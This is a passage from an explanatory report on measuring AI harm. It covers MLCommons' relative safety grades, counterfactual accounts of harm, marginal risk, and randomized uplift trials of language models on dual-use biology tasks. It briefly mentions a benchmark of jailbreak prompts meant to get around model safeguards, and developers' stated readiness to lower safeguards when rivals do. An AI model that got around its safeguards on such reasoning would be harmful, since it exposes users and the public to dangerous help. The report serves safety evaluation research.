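Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that such schemes complicate evaluation. In their study, comparing every model with one anchor took 16,500 comparisons per judge, less than a tenth of the number needed to compare all pairs. They accept that judges contradict themselves on single prompts but assume that transitivity holds well enough over a whole benchmark. This is consistent with the overall win rates, which contain no cycles. A mid-ranked anchor is probably good enough for a rough ranking. Comparing closely ranked models directly seems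 worth the extra effort, because the anchor's indirect evidence is weakest for them.

### Grading harm against a reference system

Win rates are less useful for harm, because the safer of two replies may still be dangerous. Safety benchmarks more often count the replies that break a rule. *AILuminate*, from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, does this for prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. If $S$ is the percentage of a system's replies that break the benchmark's rules and $S_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference system's percentage, most grades depend on the ratio

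$$S^* = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}.$$

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | $S$ is at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | $S^*$ is at most 0.5 |
| Good | $S^*$ is above 0.5 and below 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^*$ is at least 1.5 and below 3 |
| Poor | $S^*$ is 3 or more |

The reference system is a composite of the two "accessible" systems that score best on the benchmark. A system is accessible if its weights are relatively open and it has fewer than 15 billion parameters. The composite takes the worse of the two systems' scores, both overall and for each hazard, so it may not match any real system. MLCommons chose this rule so that at least two accessible systems would earn a grade of Good or better. It wanted the grades to reflect what widely available technology can achieve, and it expects the reference to improve over time and raise the standard.

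A system's grade can therefore change when the system does not. The rates below are invented.

| Reference system's violation rate | Ratio for a system that violates 2% of the time | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5 | Very Good |
| 2% | 1 | Good |
| 1% | 2 | Fair |
| 0.5% | 4 | Poor |

In every row, the system gives 20 violating replies in a thousand. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same grade bands for prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its reference is the accessible system with the second-best score on the unaltered prompts.

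When the reference is very safe, the absolute grade, Excellent, can make Very Good unreachable. If the reference's violation rate fell to 0.2%, a system would need a rate of 0.1% or less to be Very Good, but that rate would already make it Excellent.

### How classifier errors affect the grades

MLCommons tuned its classifiers to miss as few violations as possible, so they flag many harmless replies. *AILuminate* argues that dividing by the reference system's score substantially reduces the effect of these errors on grades, because that score has the same bias. It also warns that the margin of error around a result can span more than one grade.

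Whether the bias cancels depends on the kind of error the classifier makes. If it misses a fifth of all violations, the measured violation rates of the model and the reference both fall by a fifth, and their ratio stays the same. False alarms add to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. For example, if the classifier misses nothing but wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, a reference with a true violation rate of 4% has a measured rate of about 6.9%.

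| True violation rate | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25, Very Good | 0.58, Good |
| 4% | 1, Good | 1, Good |
| 12% | 3, Poor | 2.1, Fair |

In this invented case, false alarms make very different systems look alike. They would distort the absolute grade even more, because a system that never broke a rule would have a measured violation rate of 3% and could not be graded Excellent. Such errors affect relative grades less, but only the reference system's grade is completely unaffected.

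### Relative and absolute standards

A relative grade is useful when an absolute rate is hard to interpret. *AILuminate*'s prompts are designed to provoke bad replies, so a 2% violation rate does not mean that 2% of ordinary conversations go wrong. If MLCommons made the prompts harder, every system's rate would probably rise, but the ratios would at least show which systems did better. A buyer can also use the ratios to compare a product with the alternatives.

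A buyer cannot tell from a grade based on other models whether a product is safe enough. The results page of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art, so a dangerous system can earn that grade if the best accessible systems are also dangerous.

Ratios also don't show the amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The benchmark's grades for separate hazards can have the same problem. Suppose the reference violates 0.04% of the time on one hazard and 10% on another. A system at 0.12% on the first would be graded Poor with 1,200 violations per million replies, while a system at 5% on the second would be graded Very Good with 50,000.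 The grades could still be reasonable if each violation on the first hazard were far more serious, but the ratio contains no information about that. Publishing the violation rate beside the grade would take no extra work and would let readers judge for themselves.

A baseline set by the best current systems becomes stricter as those systems improve. Comparing each new model with whatever is already on the market, however, can loosen the standard over time. If every new model makes some kind of attack 10% more likely than the existing models do, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in overall risk.

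A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show the accumulated increase in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline excludes modern AI or includes the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports that developers use different baselines, and warns that total risk could rise undetected.

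Some companies go further and let a competitor's behaviour affect their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. At the time, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they might lower their safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protection. They reasoned that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI added that it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer can still lead others to weaken their safeguards.

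The companies' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, but Williams and colleagues doubt some of its assumptions even there. An attacker may not know that the riskier model exists, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. The company would also have to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when it struggles to assess its own. The argument mostly fails for accidents. If one chatbot gives bad advice to people in crisis, weakening a second chatbot's safeguards puts the second one's users at risk too.

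## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise happen

Under what philosophers call the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person overall if she is worse off than she would have been without it. A company relies on this idea of harm when it weakens its safeguards because a rival's model gives the same dangerous help. If an attack would have happened anyway with the rival model's help, the company's model has made nobody worse off.

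Applying the account to a model's reply takes three judgments: how well off the person is after the reply, what would have happened without it, and how well off she would have been then. The harm is how much worse off she is than she would have been. Most disputes are about the second judgment, which philosophers usually make by imagining the closest possible world, the one most like ours in which the event doesn't occur.

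### Refusing someone who needed help

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot what to do about a child who has swallowed a button battery. The chatbot refuses to answer, and she loses an hour. If it would otherwise have told her to go straight to hospital, the refusal left the child worse off and so harmed him, even if the scoring scale gives every refusal a zero.

Critics think the account counts too many omissions as harms. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, yet it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed Robin when he merely failed to benefit him.

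Hanna (2015) defends the account in *Harm*. If the Joker harmed Robin, he did so only by getting Batman to change his mind, so the change of mind must have harmed Robin too. Someone who thinks the loss too trivial to count can add a minimum size for harm and keep the rest of the account. Hanna also points out that Batman's change of mind harms Robin only if Batman would otherwise have handed over the clubs. If Batman's intention was shaky, Robin might have got nothing anyway.

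The same point applies to the battery question. If the chatbot normally answers such questions and a new filter blocked this one, the refusal harmed the child. If the chatbot never answers medical questions, the closest world without the refusal might be one in which the mother got an equally useless reply, or one in which she phoned for help at once.

### Instructions one click away

Suppose a model gives a man instructions for making a poison, and he uses the poison on his neighbour. If the model had refused, he would have found the same instructions in the next search result. The neighbour is no worse off than she would have been, so the reply did her no overall harm. If he had used the search result when the model would also have given him the instructions, the search result would have done her no overall harm either.

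Philosophers call this problem *pre-emption*. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him, but the heart attack still seems to have harmed him.

Hanna accepts that it did no overall harm, at least if it was no more painful than the cannonball, but says that it was harmful in one respect, or *pro tanto*. Similarly, a life-saving operation benefits the patient overall but is harmful in one respect because it is invasive. Hanna suggests that an event is harmful in this sense if it belongs to a group of events that together leave someone worse off. The model's reply and the search result form such a group, because removing both would have saved the neighbour, though removing only one would have changed nothing.

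Hanna uses a different comparison for free acts. If an angry man chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered, the standard account implies that the choking benefited the victim. Hanna instead compares the choking with the man not trying to hurt the victim at all. By that standard, the poisoner harmed his neighbour regardless of where he found the instructions.

### Naming a default action

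Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a formula. The user of the formula must first name a *default action* $\bar a$, the alternative with which to compare the actual one. The formula also needs a causal model, a set of equations that gives each person's outcome under each action. If an agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

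$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max(0,\ u^* - u).$$

Here $u$ is the affected person's wellbeing, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and $u^*$ is how well off she would have been if that outcome had been $y^*$. (Richens and colleagues write an integral, which becomes this sum when there is a finite list of outcomes.) The probability takes account of what actually happened, since a patient's reaction to one treatment can reveal how she would have fared without it. The maximum discards cases in which the default would have been worse. Those count towards the benefit $b$, which has the same formula with $u$ and $u^*$ swapped. Averaging over outcomes gives

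$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid \bar a] = \mathbb{E}[b] - \mathbb{E}[h].$$

The average gain over the default is therefore benefit minus harm, and two actions can have the same gain but different amounts of harm.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, who are resistant to it. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. They assume that resistance, allergy and the ability to recover untreated are independent of one another.

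A patient given Treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant to it and would have died untreated, which has a probability of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. A patient given Treatment 2 dies if she is allergic to it, which also has a probability of 0.2. Both treatments therefore raise survival from 50% to 80%. But nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the people who die after Treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The gain of 0.3 is the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is $0.3 - 0$ for Treatment 1 and $0.4 - 0.1$ for Treatment 2.

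The choice of default action matters more when evaluators compare harms than the choice of reference response does when they compare helpfulness lifts. The reference's score cancels when evaluators subtract one lift from another, but the default's outcome doesn't cancel between harms, because the harm formula discards each person's gains before averaging. These are the expected harms in the same causal model under three defaults.

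| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Treatment 2 is more harmful than Treatment 1 under the first two defaults but less harmful under the third. The default action always scores 0 because an action does no harm compared with itself.

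Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about harm choose the default, as researchers choose what to compare a drug with in a trial. Suppose a patient dies after receiving no treatment. If a doctor withheld Treatment 1 against clinical guidelines, the natural default is giving Treatment 1. It would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the harm is 0.6. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the natural default is doing nothing, and the harm is 0. They handle other omissions the same way, so a friend who keeps his own golf clubs does no harm, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for does. A developer could likewise choose answering as the default for a medical advice service but not for a recipe app.

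Harm can be calculated along chosen causal paths to handle pre-emption, where another cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a man poisons his neighbour using a model's instructions, but would have found instructions on the web if the model had not replied. The reply's total harm is 0 because the neighbour would have been poisoned anyway. To find its *direct* harm, we remove the reply but hold fixed the fact that the man did not search the web. The neighbour then stays well, so the reply did direct harm. Direct harm seems the better measure of how dangerous the reply is in itself, and total harm the better measure of what withholding it would achieve.

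### What averages leave out

A trial of Treatment 2 against no treatment would show 80% survival with the treatment and 50% without it. Those figures fit any expected harm from 0, if all the allergic patients would have died anyway, to 0.2, if all of them would have recovered. The 0.1 figure assumes that the allergy and natural recovery are independent. A trial of Treatment 1 would show the same percentages, so we can't tell from average survival which treatment kills people who would have lived. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that an action with the better average can still harm a large share of people if its effects vary a lot between them.

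Richens and colleagues maximise wellbeing minus $\lambda$ times harm, where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm gets. They applied this to a published model of how the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole relieves symptoms at different doses. With no drug as the default, they could cut expected harm by 90% relative to the most effective dose while losing only 2% of the average improvement.

They also prove, under mild assumptions, that no objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can reliably avoid needless harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make it favour an action that does more harm than an alternative that is at least as good on average. For example, a reward that penalises deaths after Treatment 2 more than deaths after Treatment 1 might work for the original disease but fail if the treatments' effects changed.

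### A default level of wellbeing

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a *default utility* $d$, the level of wellbeing taken as normal in the circumstances. An act harms someone if she ends up below that level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused her outcome instead of a better one. The paper's test of causation allows one to hold other facts fixed as they actually were. In the poison case, one can hold fixed that the man did not search, so the reply counts as a cause of the poisoning.

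In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers define the amount of harm. If $o$ is the actual outcome and $o'$ the outcome in the comparison, it is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

using whichever alternative gives the largest result.

Which option does less harm can depend on the default utility $d$. Suppose that medication keeps a patient stable at a wellbeing of 0.5, while surgery has a 90% chance of restoring her to 1 and a 10% chance of killing her, which counts as 0. If $d = 1$, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery. (The paper measures harm directly from the default here, which would give 0.5 and 0.1 and the same ordering.) If the patient has grown used to the medication and $d = 0.5$, medication does no harm and the expected harm of surgery is still 0.05. A doctor who wanted to minimise harm would operate in the first case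 but not in the second.

The two accounts disagree about a patient who dies after Treatment 1 but would have survived with Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default and say Treatment 1 did not harm her, because she would have died without it. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default level and say Treatment 1 did harm her, because Treatment 2 would have saved her. Such patients make up $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16\%$ of those who get Treatment 1. Beckers and colleagues also count everyone whom Treatment 2 kills as harmed, including people the disease would have killed. They therefore put harm at 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2, while Richens and colleagues put it at 0% and 10%.

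Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Avoiding harm would then mean leaving patients untreated rather than giving them Treatment 2, which saves far more of them. Richens and colleagues can reply that they weigh harm against wellbeing. Under their rule, Treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 3. But their drug example uses $\lambda$ values of 10 and 100, so the objection still has force. Under Beckers and colleagues' method, treating nobody would harm the 46% of patients who would die untreated but whom at least one of the treatments would have saved.

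Richens and colleagues object that the rival account counts some harmless acts as harmful. Suppose an officer leaves a soldier drowning in a river, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had gone in, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. That seems wrong, because no rescue could have worked. Holding a fact fixed in this way gave a plausible answer in the poison case, presumably because the instructions helped to bring about the poisoning, while the officer only failed to prevent a death.

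### States that are bad in themselves

The non-comparative account defines harm without reference to what would otherwise have happened. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Elizabeth Harman sets out the view that anyone who causes a person pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death has harmed that person. On this view, the poisoned neighbour was harmed because the poison caused illness, regardless of what the man would have found elsewhere. The view can also explain how someone could harm a child by conceiving him into slavery, even though he would otherwise never have existed and so has no better life to compare with his own.

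Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery win harms the winner but leaves her rich, which is hardly a bad state. They also argue that the account still depends on the comparison because it uses the word "causes", and formal tests of causation involve what would have happened otherwise. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, add that being dead is not usually considered a bad state in itself, so the account may imply that painless killing is harmless. Harman avoids this by including death in the list of bad states.

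Another option is to compare a person's condition after an event with their condition before it. *What it means for an event to harm* defends this historical baseline. Johansson and Risberg describe a counterexample in which a mother drugs her son to stop him recovering from an illness. He ends up no worse than before the drug, but she has plainly harmed him. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines two of the accounts, so that a person suffers harm if she is either worse off or badly off.

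Johansson and Risberg also raise an objection to the counterfactual account that bears on incomplete answers. In their example, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, but would otherwise have given him an even better set. The account implies that the gift harmed Robin. They propose instead that to harm people is to affect their wellbeing adversely. Their proposal gives sensible verdicts on their cases, but they don't analyze "adversely" further, so an evaluator couldn't calculate a score from it.

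### One medical answer, three defaults

Suppose a woman with flu asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The reply gives the correct maximum but doesn't mention that many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol. She takes the full dose plus a flu remedy, and spends a night in hospital. Her wellbeing over the next week is 6 out of 10 (all the numbers here are invented).

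If the chatbot had refused, she would have guessed, taken far more and ended up at 3. If she had searched the web, she would have had an even chance of finding a page with the warning and ending up at 9. Otherwise, she would have guessed and ended up at 3. If she had seen a clinician, the clinician would have asked what else she was taking, and she would have ended up at 9.

| Default | Wellbeing under the default | Average gain from the reply | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
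|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Web search | 9 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clinician's advice | 9 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

The same reply is purely beneficial if she would otherwise have got a refusal, but purely harmful if she would otherwise have seen a clinician. If she would otherwise have searched the web, the reply makes no difference on average, but there is an even chance that it left her 3 points worse off.

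Under the counterfactual account with no named default, whether the reply harmed her depends on what the chatbot would otherwise have said. If it would have given the full warning, the reply harmed her, just as Batman's second-best clubs harmed Robin. Beckers and colleagues would count the full warning among the alternatives. With a default utility of 9, the harm is 3, but with a default of 5, on the grounds that someone with flu can't expect to feel well, there is no harm. On the non-comparative account, the reply harmed her if it caused her illness, regardless of the alternatives.

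The philosopher Alastair Norcross concludes from cases like these that the conversation determines which alternative an act is compared with, and that no act harms anyone independently of that context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. Thieme's *The question-centered account of harm and benefit* proposes that each situation raises a question about what is good for the person, and that only the alternatives relevant to that question should count.

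The decision a developer faces can largely determine which baseline to use. A refusal is the right baseline for deciding whether a chatbot should answer health questions at all. A web search is better for estimating what the chatbot adds for people who are already online. A clinician's advice is the right baseline if a health service wants to replace appointments with the chatbot.

*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) compares a clinician who reads medical scans with AI to a default in which she works without it. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the AI leads her to find a cancer she would have missed in 2.5% of cases and to miss one she would have found in 1%, so missed cancers fall from 5.5% of cases to 4%. But the hospital takes the blame for most of the misses that the AI causes and gets little credit for the extra finds. Counting only the diagnoses, the value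 to the hospital rises from 0.18 without AI to 0.40 with it. Including blame and credit lowers the value with AI to about 0.15. A hospital could therefore reject a system that helps its patients on average.

None of these calculations shows who is responsible. The harm of 3 relative to a clinician doesn't show that the developer owed the woman a clinician's standard of care, that anyone could have foreseen the flu remedy, or how to divide the blame among the developer, the remedy's maker and the woman. Hanna argues that an agent's intentions, and whether the act was permissible, affect blame but not the amount of harm. For example, a boulder that falls on someone by itself harms her as much as one that somebody pushed.

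Richens and colleagues' examples make this separation harder to keep, because a duty of care helps determine the default. The doctor and the passer-by both left a patient untreated, but the harm was 0.6 for the doctor and 0 for the passer-by because only the doctor had a duty to act. If a developer's duty to users determines the default in the same way, the resulting harm score can't be evidence that the duty exists.

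## People without the model as the baseline

A judge can compare a chatbot's reply with a refusal, but can't see what the person would have done after being refused. Many people would have searched the web and found much the same information. A reply can therefore score far above a refusal and still barely change what people manage to do.

Suppose researchers ask four groups of people to clear a blocked drain. Two groups get the flat refusal and two get the careful answer. One group in each pair may also search the web. The table shows invented numbers for how many people in each group clear the drain safely.

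| | No web | Web search allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 30% | 78% |
| Careful answer | 80% | 82% |

The careful answer raises success by 50 percentage points among people with no other source, and by 4 points among people who can search the web. A judge who compares only the two texts sees something like the 50-point gap. If the request were dangerous and these people wanted to do harm, a refusal would stop 50 out of every hundred people without the web, but only 4 out of every hundred with it.

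*Uplift* is the change in what people achieve with a model, compared with a stated control condition. A person can do a task for the first time only once, so researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in what they may use.

### Differences and ratios

If a share $p_1$ of people succeed with the model and a share $p_0$ succeed in the control condition, researchers can report uplift as

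$$p_1 - p_0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The careful answer's uplift is hard to interpret without knowing the control condition. It is 4 points, or a ratio of 1.05, compared with people who could search the web, and 50 points, or a ratio of 2.7, compared with people who had only the refusal.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. With web search allowed, the careful answer raises successes by only 5% but cuts failures from 22% to 18%, which is nearly a fifth. Statisticians often use the *odds ratio* instead:

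$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

The odds ratio here is 1.28 for successes and 1/1.28 for failures, so both ways of counting give the same result. However, people tend to misread an odds ratio as a ratio of success rates. The two are close when success is rare, but the odds ratio is always farther from 1.

### An eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested novices on laboratory tasks that require skills people could misuse. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 participants to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The people who assessed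 the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people (6.6%) did so with the internet alone and four (5.2%) with the models. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. With so few completions, two more in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

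The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw with the internet alone, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other outcomes look better for the models. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the gaps was statistically significant in the full sample. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). That comparison is a little weaker, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ in ways besides access to models.

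The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more people reached the step with a model than without one. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the five tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

Whether that is reassuring depends on which number is compared with a safety limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using either the average uplift or the upper end of its interval. If the limit were a doubling of success, the average of 1.42 would fall below it, but the upper end of 2.62 would exceed it. In such a case the paper recommends a larger sample, which is expensive when each participant needs eight weeks in a laboratory.

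*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. Its researchers, who had tried out a protocol on volunteers, think these studies should describe how a model changes what people do, since nobody uses the studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. The eight-week trial partly supports this because the step-by-step record was more informative than the nine completions. But developers do make yes-or-no decisions about whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and for those they need an estimate of the effect's size and its uncertainty.

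### Biology problems at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. Participants answered questions and solved problems on a computer. The tasks came from eight sets of biology tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background switched between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, worked in one condition only, and most did a single task.

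Switching between working with and without a model lets each person serve as their own comparison, which helps with so few people. But the ten people switched in a fixed pattern instead of at random, and anyone who learned something from a model on one task could apply that knowledge to the next task without the model.

Overall, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to a little over 17% with models, a factor of roughly 3.4. The paper describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Multiplying 5% by 4.16 would wrongly suggest that assisted novices got about 21% right.

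People with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long problem on which they scored 53.4% and the control group scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper for this problem, and they suspect that this removed the models' advantage because participants no longer had to find the source, only interpret it. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models had refused to help. If it is right, giving the control group a single document was enough to eliminate a large uplift.

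Experts with the internet but no models were a more demanding baseline. Assisted novices beat them on three of the four sets with expert results, including by 41.3% to 31.0% on one and 27.7% to 22.2% on another. The experts won on the fourth, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the paper describes the novices' time as ample, so some of the novices' advantage may come from time rather than from models.

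### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet and models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | 0.79 |
| Laboratory, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 points | 1.25 |
| Biology problems at a computer | about 5% | about 17% | +12 points | about 3.4 |

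The differences for growing cells and answering questions are nearly the same, but the ratios differ widely because over half of the control group could grow cells without a model. The difference is the number of extra successes, about 120 to 140 for every thousand people who try, while the ratio is how many times more common success becomes. Someone worried about how many people could do something dangerous should probably look first at the difference, and then at how many would try.

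Some of the disagreement is real, though. The laboratory trial's pooled interval ends at 2.62, well below 3.4. Participants can copy a model's answer into a computer-based test, but they have to do laboratory work by hand. The laboratory control group also had good help, since both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

The models made mistakes that novices could not catch. On one laboratory task, people with models asked for their materials sooner than the control group but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The laboratory researchers add that experts write most benchmark questions, in technical language that a novice wouldn't know to use.

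Both studies used models from around mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither study's figures are good estimates of the uplift from current models.

### What the model can do and what its users achieve

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If these score $H$, $A$ and $HA$, uplift is $HA - H$, and $HA - A$ shows whether people with the model scored better than the model alone.

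In the computer-based study, people using models often scored lower than the models did alone. On the set where experts beat the assisted novices, models alone scored 49.2%, about twice the 25.3% scored by novices who used them. A developer who looked only at the model's own score would have wrongly predicted that the assisted novices would beat the experts. On another set, the models averaged 41.1% alone and the people using them scored 41.3%.

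People working with models did outscore the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from this test online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early, so teamwork may not explain the whole lead.

Most participants tried to check what the models told them, which is generally sensible but doesn't help much if people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The model's own score is therefore a useful warning about what people might achieve once they learn when to trust the model, but it is a poor measure of how much the model helps them now. A developer who wants to claim that a model benefits users needs to test people using it.

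Asking users whether the model helped is a poor substitute for a control group. Over the weeks of the laboratory trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. So at least one group was getting worse at guessing what would have happened otherwise.

### Keeping AI out of the control group

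Both studies gave their control group internet access without AI, which now takes some effort. The laboratory researchers used firewalls to block AI websites and the AI summaries in search results. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people reproduced the results of research papers with or without an AI coding agent, and those without it had to add "-ai" to every Google search.

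None of these methods removes ordinary web pages written by a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns about such pages. It also notes that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't buy the drug themselves.

Leaks of this kind make uplift look smaller. If a share $c$ of the control group secretly uses the model and gets its full benefit, the trial measures

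$$(1-c)(p_1 - p_0).$$

A true uplift of 10 points would appear as 8 if a fifth of the control group cheated by using AI. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI for study, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

Participants also know which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people without AI may work harder to prove a point, which would hide some of the uplift, or become discouraged, which would exaggerate it. In the laboratory trial, both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so neither reaction seems to have been strong.

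A control group that uses no AI at all is unrealistic, because hardly anyone now lacks access to it. Someone refused by today's chatbot can read an AI summary at the top of a search page, or download an older model and ask that. A trial that blocks all AI for the control group measures how much AI as a whole adds, whereas letting the group use whatever people normally use shows how much one new model adds, which will usually be less. Researchers could include both control groups in the same trial, but they would need to recruit more people.

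### Comparing a new model with those already released

*Marginal risk* is the risk that one model adds to what already exists. A developer deciding whether to release a model can change only this added risk. This is the argument for lowering safeguards when a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help.

Small increases in risk add up, as with the ten releases that each made an attack 10% more likely. Each increase can also be too small for a trial to detect. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of people who attempt something dangerous would succeed with the technology of some fixed year, and that each of ten releases adds 2 percentage points. The success rate would then reach 30%.

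With the usual two-sided 5% test, a trial needs about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%. Detecting the full rise from 10% to 30% takes only about 60 in each group. Ten developers could therefore each run a respectable trial against the previous model and truthfully report no detectable increase. A comparison with the fixed year would detect the full rise with fewer people than the laboratory trial used.

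Success rates are only part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. In the simplest version, the expected damage is the product of these four factors, so a language model that raises each by 20% roughly doubles it, since $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$. A trial that measured only the chance of success would show just a 20% increase.

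Murray and colleagues measure risk against a fixed baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above this baseline. The increases are based on estimates by experts and by language models playing experts, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

How long a released model stays in the baseline depends on how its developer released it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* explains that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights people have downloaded. Each open release therefore permanently raises the baseline for later models. The paper accepts comparisons with existing models as one piece of evidence but rejects them as the basis for releasing more open models. It also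 notes that models without adequate safeguards are already widespread, so a developer who can choose which model to compare against can nearly always find a worse one.

The argument for using marginal risk still holds for a decision about a single release. But marginal risk doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable, and if every developer relies on it, nobody is responsible for the total.

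### Reference years in safety frameworks

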